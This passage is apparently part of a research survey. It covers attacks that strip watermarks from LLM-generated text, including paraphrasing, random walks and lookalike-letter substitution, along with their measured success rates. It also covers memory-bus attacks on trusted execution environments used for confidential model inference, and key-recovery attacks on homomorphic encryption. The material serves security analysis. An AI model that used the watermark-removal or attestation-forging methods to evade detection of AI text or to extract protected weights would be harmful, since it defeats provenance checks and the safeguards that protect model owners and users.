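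The main uncertainty is the quality of the rewrites, which Diaa, Aremu and Lukas measured only with automatic methods. They mainly used Llama-3-8B as the judge, and the *Sandcastles* results show that such judges miss a lot of damage. If people rejected 60% of these rewrites too, the success rate would fall from 97% to about 39%. That would still be far above the average for random walks, but nobody has shown that the same rejection rate applies.

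*Character-Level Perturbations Disrupt LLM Watermarks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an even simpler attack. It replaces a letter in the middle of a word with one that looks almost the same, such as an "s" with a small accent. The reader may not notice, but the detector now splits the word into at least three tokens. If each green list depends on one preceding token, changing a letter disturbs the marks of about four tokens, compared with two for substituting a synonym.

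The table shows how often random changes removed the watermark from text generated by LLaMA-3-8B. The attacker needed neither access to the detector nor any knowledge of the watermark. Unigram is a version of the green-list method that uses the same list throughout.

| Watermark | Synonyms, 10% of tokens | Letters, 10% of tokens | Synonyms, 50% of tokens | Letters, 50% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
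| Green list | 13.6% | 22.6% | 96.8% | 98.3% |
| SynthID | 10.6% | 18.2% | 96.9% | 99.7% |
| Unigram | 5.6% | 15.6% | 53.7% | 82.9% |
| DIP | 71.9% | 81.5% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Unbias | 74.6% | 77.5% | 99.4% | 99.6% |

Fifteen people rated the quality of 200 texts on a scale from 0 to 3. The watermarked originals scored 2.63 on average, compared with 2.48 for whole-sentence rewrites, 2.24 for letter changes and 1.26 for synonym substitutions. Changing letters therefore causes visible but moderate damage.

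The attacker can also choose which letters to change. In a second attack, the researchers trained an imitation of the detector on thousands of texts with scores from the real one, then used it to search for the most damaging positions to change. This attack succeeded about 65% of the time for LLaMA-3-8B and a smaller model, OPT-1.3B, while changing at most 10% of the tokens. They also adapted the random walk to accept any change that lowered the imitation's score. This version succeeded only 26% to 31% of the time, which suggests that the random walk is a poor attack.

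A developer can convert lookalike letters back before running the detector, or treat their presence as suspicious. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reply that an attacker can get around any fixed defence by choosing a different kind of change, such as typing errors. They report that an attack combining several kinds of change defeated the defences they tested. But readers notice typing errors more easily than lookalike letters.

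### Newer tests and stronger models

Two studies offer evidence for both sides of this dispute. In *Vaporizer*, Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026) tested word changes, machine translation and paraphrasing, and concluded that an attacker can remove current watermarks with "reasonable effort", although success varied between watermarks. They relied on automatic measures of quality. *MarkSec* (2026) compared attacks under common conditions and found that their ranking depends on the definition of success and on the automatic quality check. It warns that counting removals alone can overstate how practical an attack is.

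The experiments by Harel-Canada and colleagues and by Diaa, Aremu and Lukas used target models with at most 70 billion weights, far fewer than the largest models have. Removal could be harder with a better target, because a small model's rewrite would lower the quality of the text more. But attackers can use better models too, and Diaa, Aremu and Lukas found that larger rewriting models produced better text at similar evasion rates.

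### Three claims about watermarks

The claim that no watermark survives every attacker is true but not very informative, since someone can always rewrite a text by hand or use an equally good unmarked model. The theorem extends the claim to attackers with weaker models, but only if they can judge quality reliably and run a random walk long enough to mix. Neither condition held in the *Sandcastles* tests. A developer who relied on the theorem alone might wrongly reject a watermark, because the theorem assumes an idealised attacker with a perfect judge of quality.

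There is much better evidence that particular watermarks fail against cheap attacks than that no strong watermark can exist. The green-list method, Gumbel-max and several others fail even when the attacker has no detector and spends only a few dollars. It is less certain how often the rewritten text is as good as the original. The developer of a new watermark should therefore train an attack against it and have people review the results before calling it robust.

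A watermark may still deter people who make no effort to remove it, since neither result rules this out. In the tests by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, detectors separated marked from unmarked texts almost perfectly before any attack. Zhang, Edelman and colleagues expect weak watermarks to make cheating less convenient and to help keep AI-generated text out of training data. But these studies measured detection, not whether users changed their behaviour. The deterrent may also weaken as removal gets easier. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas have published their trained rewriting models, so a user doesn't have to spend the $10 to train one.

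## Confidential inference on trusted hardware

Designers put only part of a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) because older TEEs had little memory and couldn't use a GPU. Newer server processors can run a whole virtual machine in a TEE, and some NVIDIA GPUs have their own, so a company can protect the entire model and its customers' prompts while the model runs. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that with a TEE, a cloud provider can run the chip while the chip's maker secures it and someone else controls the data. Three attacks published in 2025 showed that whoever runs the chip can still undermine its security.

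### One request from prompt to reply

Suppose a hospital sends a patient's notes to a company's model, which runs in another firm's data centre. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the request involves five steps:

1. *Attestation.* The hardware computes hashes of the program in the TEE and signs them, along with a public key that the TEE has just created. The hospital checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the program it expects.
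2. *Key release.* The TEE sends its attestation to the model owner's key server. If the check succeeds, the server encrypts the key to the weights so that only this TEE can read it. The TEE needs this key only when it loads the model.
3. *Decryption.* The TEE decrypts the weights. The hospital encrypts the notes with the TEE's public key, and the TEE decrypts those too.
4. *Computation.* The processor encrypts the weights and notes again and sends them to the GPU, which decrypts them in its own protected memory and runs the model.
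5. *Reply.* The GPU encrypts the answer for the processor, which encrypts it for the hospital.

The data centre operator carries all these messages but can't read them if everything works. The table shows whom the other two parties have to trust instead.

| Step | The hospital must trust | The model owner must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The processor's maker | The processor's maker |
| Key release | Nobody new | Whoever controls the key server |
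| Decryption | Whoever checked that the program doesn't save or forward prompts | Whoever checked that the program doesn't leak weights |
| Computation | The GPU's maker | The GPU's maker |
| Reply | Nobody new | The hospital, which could train a copy on the answers |

Reading the program's source code is not enough to check it, because whoever compiles it could add a function that copies prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest a build process that always produces the same file from the same source. The model owner can then publish the program, and the hospital and the operator can each compile the source and compare the results. A hospital that cannot check the program has to trust the model owner.

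The model owner can keep the key that decrypts the weights in one of three places. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, but then the owner has to trust the provider it wanted to exclude. If the owner runs a key server elsewhere, its engineers must write the attestation check correctly. The owner can also generate and keep the key inside the TEE, which RAND requires for models that need its two highest security levels. Wherever the key server runs, the owner must revoke old program versions' access to the key. Otherwise the operator can start a retired version with a known flaw, let it fetch the key, and use the flaw to read the weights.

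A service can also decrypt prompts at the provider's front end and pass them to the TEE in readable form. The hospital's connection is still encrypted, and the weights may be well protected, but the provider can read every prompt. The hospital should ask where the service decrypts prompts.

### What the chip makers promise

Intel and AMD assume an attacker who may control the operating system and the hypervisor, the program that runs a server's virtual machines. They exclude attackers who attach a device to the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory chips. In *TEE.fail* (2025), a security notice about one such attack, Intel keeps physical attacks of this kind out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations because these attacks are out of scope.

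*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments, patents and open-source drivers to reconstruct how NVIDIA's H100 works, because NVIDIA has published only high-level descriptions of its confidential GPUs. According to the paper, NVIDIA assumes an attacker with all the abilities that processor makers assume, plus some others. This attacker can read and alter traffic between the processor and the GPU, change the GPU's firmware, or unplug the GPU and reattach it. NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip's package to probe the memory inside.

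The H100 has to keep code and data readable in its own memory while it computes. Physically reading that memory is much harder than attaching a device to a memory bus, because the memory is in the same package as the GPU chip, and opening the package could easily destroy the chip. However, the GPU can't run confidentially by itself. It needs a TEE on an Intel or AMD processor, which handles the weights and prompts first, so the complete system is only as well protected against physical attacks as that processor.

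The H100 belongs to Hopper, the first generation of NVIDIA chips with this feature. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s but could connect only one to each confidential virtual machine, because their system didn't support more. One H100 has 80 GB of memory, enough for at most 40 billion weights at two bytes each. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), one confidential machine used eight B200s, from the later Blackwell generation, and encrypted the traffic between them. Using several GPUs together in this way makes the protection practical for much larger models.

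Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, also describe the weights as encrypted in the B200's memory, but they tested only speed and assumed the system was secure. Given what Gu and colleagues found on the H100, a model owner shouldn't rely on their description without confirmation from NVIDIA.

The protection slows inference only slightly when the software is well configured. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik et al., 2025) measured a 4–8% loss of throughput on H100s. Asad and Grunseid found a loss of 1–3% on B200s with well-configured software, and 30–40% with unsuitable configurations. Much of the difference comes from how the software sends commands, because each command crosses an encrypted channel. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per step, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long when the software sent the commands separately, and 1.04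 times as long when it sent them as a single bundle. A company with such GPUs has little reason to leave part of a model outside the TEE to save time.

### Repeated values in encrypted memory

Intel and AMD's server TEEs encrypt memory deterministically. The result depends on the key, the data and the memory address, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext.

Suppose a program stores one patient's test result after another at the same address. The ciphertexts here are invented.

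| Patient | Result | Ciphertext |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Positive | 7c1f |
| 2 | Negative | e09a |
| 3 | Positive | 7c1f |
| 4 | Positive | 7c1f |

An observer on the memory bus sees only the last column but can tell that patients 1, 3 and 4 had the same result. If the observer knows that patient 1 tested positive, they can infer the other results. The observer now has a dictionary for that address, in which 7c1f means "positive" and e09a means "negative". At another address, "positive" would have a different ciphertext, so the observer would need a new dictionary.

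Such encryption fails the Left/Right game, as does any cipher that always encrypts the same message in the same way. But a thief who copies the whole memory only once sees one ciphertext per address, so has no repetitions to compare. Deterministic encryption can therefore be adequate against this thief but not against an operator who watches the memory for an hour.

Encrypting with a number that changes at every write would hide repetitions. Intel's older version for personal computers did this, but *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel gave up this protection on servers to raise the amount of encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

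A dictionary works only when a memory location has few possible values. Model weights are hard to recover this way because each 16-byte encryption block can hold eight two-byte weights, and an observer can't list all 2¹²⁸ possible blocks. Secret keys are easier to recover because a program that signs a message often processes a secret number in small pieces and, for each piece, looks up one entry in a short table of known values. An observer who recognises the entry's ciphertext learns that piece, and can eventually work out the signing key.

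### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

Researchers published three attacks of this kind in September and October 2025. Intel's SGX protects single programs, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect whole virtual machines. DDR5 is the newer generation of memory.

| Attack | Affected systems | Equipment cost | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX with DDR4 | Under $1,000 | A key that signs attestations |
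| Battering RAM | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Under €50 | The ability to read and change memory protected by SGX |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from inside an AMD virtual machine |

WireTap and TEE.fail only read memory traffic and use a dictionary. In Battering RAM, the device behaves normally at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, its developers told The Hacker News (2025). The attacker can then corrupt encrypted data or replay an old copy. Intel confirms that attackers can use either WireTap or Battering RAM to attack its attestation keys.

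All three attacks require physical access to the server. KU Leuven, where some of the Battering RAM researchers work, describes this access as limited. For TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues also changed the server's operating system. An outsider might struggle to get access to both the hardware and the operating system, but the operator already has it.

The low cost undermines the argument that only well-funded laboratories can carry out such attacks. Chuang and colleagues report that earlier work put the cost of the equipment at about $170,000, and that Intel can't fix the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. Software can hide some repetitions, but The Hacker News says this is likely to be expensive. In October 2025, it reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

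A stolen attestation key does more damage than the loss of one machine's data. An attacker who has it can sign a statement that any program is running in a genuine, fully updated TEE, even if there is no TEE. If the model owner's key server accepts attestations from any genuine Intel processor, it will send the attacker the key that decrypts the weights. The attacker doesn't have to enter the data centre where the model runs and could forge the attestation with a second-hand server, but would still need the encrypted weights and a connection to the key server.

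GPU attestation doesn't prevent this. An NVIDIA attestation shows that a genuine GPU somewhere is in confidential mode, but the user relies on the processor's TEE to confirm that this GPU is the one running the model. Chuang and colleagues forged the processor's attestation and presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. This let them pass the checks with a language-model application that ran without TEE protection, and they didn't have to steal a key from the GPU.

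### Can the operator be both guard and suspect?

The makers' exclusion is reasonable if the operator protects the machine from other people. Large data centres have guards, biometric locks and cameras, and an attacker would have to get past all of them to attach a device to a server. But the operator decides who may enter. Chuang and colleagues point out that server TEEs rely on the operator for physical security, even though many applications use them to avoid trusting the operator.

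At a large cloud provider, the exclusion of physical attacks works well against outsiders and fairly well against a single dishonest employee. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, notes that a physical attack would need several people, any of whom might report it. The post quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, as saying that "one whistleblower destroys your multi-billion dollar business." The provider's incentives are therefore a good reason to expect honest behaviour, but the hardware doesn't enforce it.

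A dishonest provider might not need a physical attack. Google's servers pass configuration tables to each virtual machine at startup, and these tables can contain code with access to the machine's protected memory. According to the post, Google published no signed reference values for checking the tables, so it could insert a backdoor through them.

Governments are another concern. The post says the US government issued over 11,000 national security letters in 2023, each demanding records and forbidding the recipient to mention the demand. These letters don't order a provider to attach a device to a running server, so a TEE may still help if the provider keeps no readable prompts. The post also claims that governments could obtain keys from Intel or AMD, which it admits is speculative.

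At a small hosting company, the owner may also be the administrator and the only person with a key to the server room. That person could carry out the attack without anyone noticing, and the company has less reputation to lose. The post adds that a standard attestation from such a host looks the same as one from a machine in an attacker's garage. Several blockchain networks had let strangers' machines join if those machines had a valid attestation. After the attacks, every network that published a response either already had further admission controls or added them.

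*At a customer's own site*, the answer depends on what the TEE is supposed to protect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list such sites as a use for confidential inference because a developer can install a model there without sharing its weights. But the customer has the machine, unlimited time with it, and possibly a reason to copy the model. Excluding physical attacks therefore excludes the main attacker if the claim is that the customer can't get the weights. The exclusion is not a problem if the claim is only that the developer can't read the customer's prompts, since the customer guards its own building.

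RAND's two highest security levels require TEEs with protection against physical attacks, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic note. Intel and AMD don't promise this protection for the memory bus in their current server TEEs, so a developer who uses them can meet the requirement only if the data centre protects the bus.

### Attesting who manages the machine

If physical security depends on the operator, users at least need to know who the operator is. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a way to prove the operator's identity. Each processor has a unique number, the chip ID, which appears in its attestation or in the maker's accompanying certificate. An organisation signs the chip IDs of the machines it manages and publishes the resulting certificates. The user checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the chip ID matches one of the organisation's certificates.

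Suppose a cloud company has signed chip IDs 101, 102 and 103, and an attacker extracts the attestation key from their own server, whose chip ID is 999. The attacker can forge a statement about what program the server is running, but the chip maker's certificate links the key to chip 999. The cloud company never signed that ID, so the user rejects the attestation. If the model owner's key server makes the same check, the attacker can't use a key from a second-hand server to get the company's weights.

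In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about five milliseconds. The prototype works with Intel's and AMD's TEEs, and with Arm's in an emulator. It doesn't cover GPUs, so the program in the processor's TEE must still check that the right GPU is attached. The organisation can withdraw a certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

TEE Anchor explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. An employee who extracts the key from chip 101 could therefore take it home and produce forged attestations that pass both checks until someone notices and the company withdraws the certificate. For the three settings, this means:

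- A large cloud provider's signature is valuable, because it rules out every machine except those behind the provider's own guards.
- A small host's signature is worth only as much as the host's honesty and locks.
- A customer's signature doesn't protect the model owner's weights, because it only confirms that the customer has the machine. It can still help the customer make sure that its prompts go only to its own servers.

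Other proposals differ mainly in who vouches for the machine.

| Proposal | Who vouches | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | Intel processors only |
| AMD's VLEK | AMD, for registered cloud providers | AMD processors only |
| Data Center Execution Assurance | The cloud provider, through a separate security module | The module can have flaws of its own, and a check takes 300–550 milliseconds |
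| Proof of Cloud | An alliance whose members inspect machines | Inspections are slow and costly |

Sakurai reports that Intel now ships its version, though the Ritual engineer's post had described the tools as unavailable. Only Proof of Cloud provides evidence from someone other than the operator or the chip maker, which makes it the most useful of these for a small host. But an inspection shows where a machine was on the day of the visit, and a host could still attach a device the following week.

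### Assuming a semi-honest provider

Some designs assume a less dangerous operator. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents Talaria, a design for a provider that runs its own model. The provider keeps the weights on an ordinary GPU and hosts a virtual machine for the customer in a TEE. The TEE handles the prompt, the answer and all the operations that don't use weights. For operations that do use weights, it adds a random mask to the inputs, sends them to the GPU and removes the mask's effect from the result.

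Huang and colleagues assume that both sides are semi-honest and follow the protocol. They argue that customers would leave a provider caught tampering. This is plausible for a large company with a reputation to protect, but much less so for a small host. The design also wouldn't protect a developer who rents GPUs from an untrusted data centre, because the weights are readable there.

A provider can follow the protocol and still read the memory bus of its own server, as the WireTap attack does. Huang and colleagues exclude physical attacks in a separate assumption, which Talaria needs as much as any other TEE design does. To accept the security claim, a customer therefore has to accept this assumption as well as the argument about tampering.

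A more basic problem is that the provider in Talaria can cancel the masks without breaking any rule of the protocol. At setup, the TEE creates a fixed set of vectors and sends them to the GPU, which multiplies them by the weights. Every later mask is a random combination of these vectors, much like the reused noise that Saini and colleagues exploited. Their attacker first had to learn how to cancel the masks, but Talaria's provider already has the vectors, so it can cancel the masks at once and is left with combinations of the customer's secret numbers.

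The number of vectors creates a conflict between protecting the prompts and protecting the weights. Suppose each token has d internal numbers and the set contains m vectors. If m is smaller than d, the provider can form at least d − m independent combinations of those numbers that no mask hides. If m equals d, the masks can hide everything, but the customer's TEE then has enough results to solve for the weights, and only the restrictions on its software prevent this. Huang and colleagues choose m smaller than d to protect the weights, but their argument that the prompts are protected assumes masks that cover the whole space, which fewer than d vectors can't do in the protocol as they describe it.

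The Talaria paper reports that the system reduced the accuracy of existing token reconstruction attacks from over 97.5% to an average of 1.34%. This is reassuring only if the attacks cancelled the masks before trying to recover the text, because a semi-honest provider could do that.

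## Confidential inference on encrypted data

Trusted hardware has to decrypt a prompt before the model can use it, so anyone who breaks the hardware can read the prompt. Homomorphic encryption removes this step by letting a server calculate with encrypted numbers and return an encrypted result without ever having the key. A hospital could encrypt a patient's notes, have a company's model process them, and decrypt the answer on its own computer. An operator with a device on the server's memory bus would see only ciphertexts.

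The server can keep the weights in readable form, so this arrangement protects the hospital but not a developer who rents the server. It is also slow, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it wasn't yet practical for large-scale inference. *Application-Aware Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*, by Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues, cites smaller uses, such as genome studies and image classification.

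### Arithmetic on encrypted numbers

A toy scheme shows how this works. All its arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by 97, and the hospital's secret key is s = 5. To encrypt a message m, the hospital picks a random number a and a small random error e, called noise. It sends a together with:

b = m + e − a × s

For m = 30, a = 12 and e = 2, b is 32 − 60 = −28, which is 69 modulo 97. To decrypt, the hospital computes b + a × s = 69 + 60 = 129, which is 32 modulo 97, the message plus the noise.

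Suppose the hospital also encrypts 10 with a = 20 and e = −1, which gives b = 6. The server adds the two ciphertexts and gets a = 32 and b = 75. The hospital decrypts this to 75 + 160 = 235, which leaves 41. This is 1 more than the correct sum of 40 because the two errors add up to 1. The server can also multiply a ciphertext by a weight it knows, which multiplies the error too.

In real systems, the key typically consists of thousands of numbers, and the modulus, which is 97 here, can have dozens of digits. As in Regev's scheme, the noise is there to stop anyone from solving for the key.

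*Exact* schemes leave enough space between possible messages for decryption to round the noise away. *Approximate* schemes treat the noise like a rounding error and leave it in the result. The main approximate scheme is CKKS, which Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song published in 2017. Bergamaschi, Costache and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the Security of Approximate FHE with Noise-Flooding Countermeasures*, count such schemes among the most efficient and consider them particularly suitable for machine learning. (FHE stands for fully homomorphic encryption.)

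*Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (Narasimhan, 2026) explains that CKKS handles decimals by multiplying each number by a scaling factor and rounding the result to a whole number. With a factor of 1,000, 0.312 becomes 312 and 2.5 becomes 2,500. Their product is 780,000, which is 0.78 with a factor of 1,000,000, so the server divides by 1,000 to restore the original factor. Each such division uses up part of the modulus, which limits how many multiplications the server can do in a row. A computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping can restore the modulus so that the server can continue. One ciphertext holds many numbers in separate slots, and the server can process them all at once. The server can only add and multiply, so functions such as ReLU need a polynomial approximation.

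### How a decrypted result reveals the key

For years, cryptographers considered IND-CPA security sufficient for homomorphic encryption. In this model, the attacker can encrypt chosen messages but never sees a decrypted result. Leaving out decrypted results seemed harmless because an attacker who knows the inputs and the computation can work out the correct result anyway.

In CKKS, however, the decrypted result is only approximately correct. Suppose the hospital releases the result 32 from the toy scheme, and an attacker has the ciphertext, a = 12 and b = 69. The attacker knows that 69 + 12s leaves a remainder of 32 when divided by 97, so 12s is equivalent to 32 − 69 = −37, or 60. Therefore s = 5, which is the whole key, and the attacker can decrypt everything else the hospital has encrypted with it.

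If the hospital releases 30 instead, the same calculation gives 12s = 58 and s = 21, which is wrong because the equation is off by noise the attacker doesn't know. In the toy scheme the attacker could try a few values for the noise, but a real ciphertext contains thousands of noise values, too many to guess.

Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio discovered this attack on CKKS in 2020. The attacker can follow the protocol and needs only to see a ciphertext and its decrypted value. *Making CKKS More Secure*, a post by the developers of the open-source encryption library OpenFHE, gives a realistic example. Several organisations encrypt their data under a common key, and a host trains a model on all of it. Each organisation then receives the decrypted model, and one of them could use it to recover the key and read the others' data.

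A server that follows the protocol can't carry out this attack if a hospital doesn't share its decrypted results. The developers of Microsoft's SEAL library responded to the discovery by warning users not to share decrypted CKKS results. But a hospital may have good reasons to share them, for example to report a wrong answer to the company that runs the model.

### The IND-CPA-D game

Li and Micciancio defined a stronger game, IND-CPA-D, in which the attacker also sees decrypted results of honest computations. Brzuska, Canard and colleagues, in *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE*, describe it as an extension of the Left/Right game:

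1. A referee generates the keys, flips a coin to choose Left or Right, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages. For each pair, the referee encrypts the first message in the Left setting and the second in the Right setting.
3. The attacker can ask the referee to run a computation on any of these ciphertexts. The referee returns the encrypted result and records what the correct result would be in each setting.
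4. The attacker can ask for the decryption of any recorded ciphertext if its correct result is the same in both settings.
5. The attacker names the setting.

Without the condition in step 4, the attacker could ask for the decryption of a pair such as (30, 40) and win immediately. The referee decrypts the actual ciphertext instead of reading out the recorded result. This makes no difference with an exact scheme, but with CKKS the attacker can submit the pair (30, 30), receive 32 and calculate the key.

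Brzuska and colleagues also found that if a scheme always decrypts correctly, every version of IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA, whether the attacker may submit one pair of different messages or many. For approximate schemes, security in the one-pair version doesn't imply security in the many-pair version, so a claim of IND-CPA-D security for CKKS should state which version it means.

### Noise flooding

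The usual defence, noise flooding, adds fresh random noise to a decrypted result before anyone else sees it. The fresh noise must be much larger than the original noise it hides. Suppose the original noise is a whole number from −3 to 3, the fresh noise is a whole number from −1 to 1, and the attacker knows that the correct result is 30. If the hospital releases 34, the original noise must have been 3. If the fresh noise instead ranges from −1,000 to 1,000 (with a larger modulus), all seven possible values of the original noise fit 34 equally well.

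Alexandru and colleagues use fresh noise from a bell curve with this standard deviation:

√12 × 2^(k/2) × t

Here t is an estimate of the largest noise the computation can produce, and k is a security level in bits, which an attacker can't lower by using more computing power. A level of k = 60 has been considered acceptable for some applications that release only a few results. At that level, the fresh noise is about 3.7 billion times as large as t, so it would ruin nearly ten more decimal digits of the result. To keep the same precision, the developer has to increase the scaling factor by about 32 bits, which requires a larger modulus and slows every computation.

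Each released result gives the attacker slightly more information. Alexandru and colleagues warn that with k = 60, using the same key for around a billion of the hospital's computations could lead to a total break.

Protecting CKKS may require less loss of precision. *IND-CPA-D and KR-D Security With Reduced Noise from the HintLWE Problem* (Ogilvie, 2025) proves security with much less added noise, and a loss of only two bits of precision is enough in many practical settings. The proof uses the noise that CKKS already creates when it restores the scaling factor, so the low figure applies when that noise is larger than the noise from other sources. The paper also gives a method in which the amount of added noise doesn't depend on the number of released results.

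### Which computations may the attacker choose?

Noise flooding works only if the noise estimate t is right. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues (2024) recovered keys from OpenFHE with noise flooding turned on (*Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures*). In one attack, the library estimates the noise for a sum of many separate ciphertexts, but the attacker then adds copies of a single ciphertext.

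Errors in 10,000 separate ciphertexts partly cancel, so their sum is typically about 100 times as large as one error. But 10,000 copies of a single ciphertext all contain the same error, so their sum is 10,000 times as large. An estimate that assumes separate ciphertexts is then 100 times too small, and so is the fresh noise based on it. Another attack by Guo and colleagues sets the parameters for a certain number of inputs and then uses many more. They conclude that libraries should use worst-case estimates instead of average ones.

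Alexandru and colleagues reply that these attacks misuse the library, because they set its parameters for one computation and then run another. They add that a worst-case noise estimate for the original sum wouldn't be enough, since the attacker could pick a third computation with even more noise. The standard IND-CPA-D game allows every computation that the parameters permit, and keeping all of them secure often requires impractically large parameters.

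Alexandru and colleagues propose an *application-aware* version of the game. The attacker must first name the application, meaning a set of computations and the inputs allowed for each. The referee generates keys for that application and ends the game if the attacker asks for anything else. They prove that noise flooding is secure in this game if the estimate is correct for the named application. The game excludes the attacks by Guo and colleagues because those attacks use computations or inputs outside the named application.

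Two of the reply's four authors, Micciancio and Yuriy Polyakov, have a stake in the dispute. According to OpenFHE, they had helped develop the noise countermeasure in another library, PALISADE. But the reply's main argument is sound when someone other than the attacker fixes the computation. A neural network performs the same additions and multiplications for every prompt, so the hospital and the company can agree on them before the hospital generates its keys. An outsider who sees only the released answers can't change what the server runs. The standard game gives this attacker more power than it has, and a hospital that required security under that game might reject a secure service.

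The argument is much weaker for a service that lets its users submit their own computations, because an attacker could be one of those users. The argument also depends on the people who configure the software getting many things right. Alexandru and colleagues suggest that the hospital check its inputs before encrypting them, since the server can't read them, and that the server check that each computation belongs to the application. Libraries can detect many mistakes, but Alexandru and colleagues know of no design that catches every violation, and write that the user is "ultimately responsible".

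Even a careful user can enter the wrong value for one OpenFHE setting, which is discussed in a reply in *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, a thread on the library's forum. Users enter the number of additions they need, and the library assumes that the additions use independent inputs. If a user doubles a ciphertext ten times, the result contains 1,024 copies of the original noise after only ten additions. According to the reply, the user should enter 2ⁿ instead of n for n doublings, because the library doesn't yet accept a more detailed description.

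The application-aware game therefore corrects an attacker model that was too strong, provided the software enforces the application. If the software only tells users what to avoid, the relevant attackers can still break a defence that satisfies the game's definition.

### Exact schemes that make mistakes

Li and Micciancio had also shown that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for exact schemes, and OpenFHE's post advised users of those schemes that IND-CPA was still enough. But the equivalence holds only if decryption errors are extremely rare.

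An attacker may be able to cause such errors. In an exact version of the toy scheme, the noise is a multiple of 7, and the last step of decryption takes the remainder after division by 7. To encrypt 0 with a = 12 and e = 2, the hospital computes b = 0 + 7 × 2 − 60 = −46, which is 51 modulo 97. Decryption gives 51 + 60 = 111, which is 14 modulo 97. Dividing 14 by 7 leaves a remainder of 0, the original value.

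The attacker now adds up 14 copies of this ciphertext, so the hidden number becomes 14 × 14 = 196. This exceeds the modulus and leaves a remainder of 2, so decryption returns 2 instead of 0. This wrong answer is the original noise. The attacker then knows that 51 + 12s leaves a remainder of exactly 14, so 12s leaves 60, and again s = 5.

Alexandru and colleagues report that specialists discussed such an attack by email in October 2020. In 2024, two research groups published similar attacks on OpenFHE and other libraries. Brzuska and colleagues conclude that exact schemes fail IND-CPA-D if an attacker can find or cause decryption errors with non-negligible probability.

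Alexandru and colleagues again attribute most of these attacks to parameters chosen for a different computation. But some of the attacks worked with a library's default settings, which allowed an error probability of 2⁻⁴⁰ (about one in a trillion) in TFHE-rs and 2⁻¹⁷ (about one in 131,000) in Concrete-python. Alexandru and colleagues call the TFHE-rs default a weakness of the library. Users who kept the defaults hadn't misused the library, so better instructions wouldn't have protected them.

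Exact schemes also need noise flooding if several organisations each hold part of the key. To decrypt a result, each organisation publishes a partial decryption, and the noise in these partial decryptions can reveal parts of the key.

### An attack that needs one bit per query

A server that breaks the rules can recover the key without seeing any decrypted numbers. *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack on a client, such as the hospital, that decrypts each result and checks whether its numbers are in the expected range. If the check fails, the client reports an error or tries again. The server sees only whether the client accepted the result. Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack on RSA encryption also relied on such reactions.

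The server first makes an encryption of the secret key. In the toy scheme, a public encryption of 0 decrypts to b + a × s = e. If the server adds 10 to a, the modified ciphertext decrypts to 10s + e. The server still can't read s, but it can now calculate with it. In CKKS, the key is usually a long list of numbers, each −1, 0 or 1. The server uses the client's public keys to move each number into its own slot.

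The server then multiplies one slot by 4 and all the others by 0, and sends the result to the client. Suppose the client accepts numbers between −1 and 1. If the client rejects the result, the server subtracts 4 from the slot and sends the new result.

| Number in the key | Slot in first query | Client's reaction | Slot in second query | Client's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accepts | – | – |
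| 1 | 4 | Rejects | 0 | Accepts |
| −1 | −4 | Rejects | −8 | Rejects |

Recovering a key of N numbers therefore takes at most 2N queries, or about 1.67N if two-thirds of the numbers aren't 0. No attack that relies only on these reactions could do much better, because such a key contains about 1.585N bits of information and each reaction reveals at most one bit.

Some systems use sparse keys, in which nearly all the numbers are 0. The server can then test many numbers at once and split a group in half only if the client rejects it. Once the server knows which numbers aren't 0, it can calculate their signs from the public key without further queries.

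| Numbers in the key | Numbers that aren't 0 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 32 | 338 |
| 4,096 | About two-thirds | 6,832 |
| 65,536 | 128 | 1,801 |
| 65,536 | About two-thirds | 109,232 |

The attack recovered the complete key in every test. Bian and colleagues ran it on Lattigo, a widely used library, but simulated the client's reactions, so they haven't shown that any real service is vulnerable. If a hospital sent 100 requests a day and the server got one reaction to each, 1,801 queries would take 18 days and 109,232 would take about three years. Automatic retries would speed this up, but changing the key would force the server to start again.

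The attack works only if the server can see the client's reaction and has the public keys that let it move numbers between slots. Clients usually publish these keys for bootstrapping, but many simpler applications don't need them.

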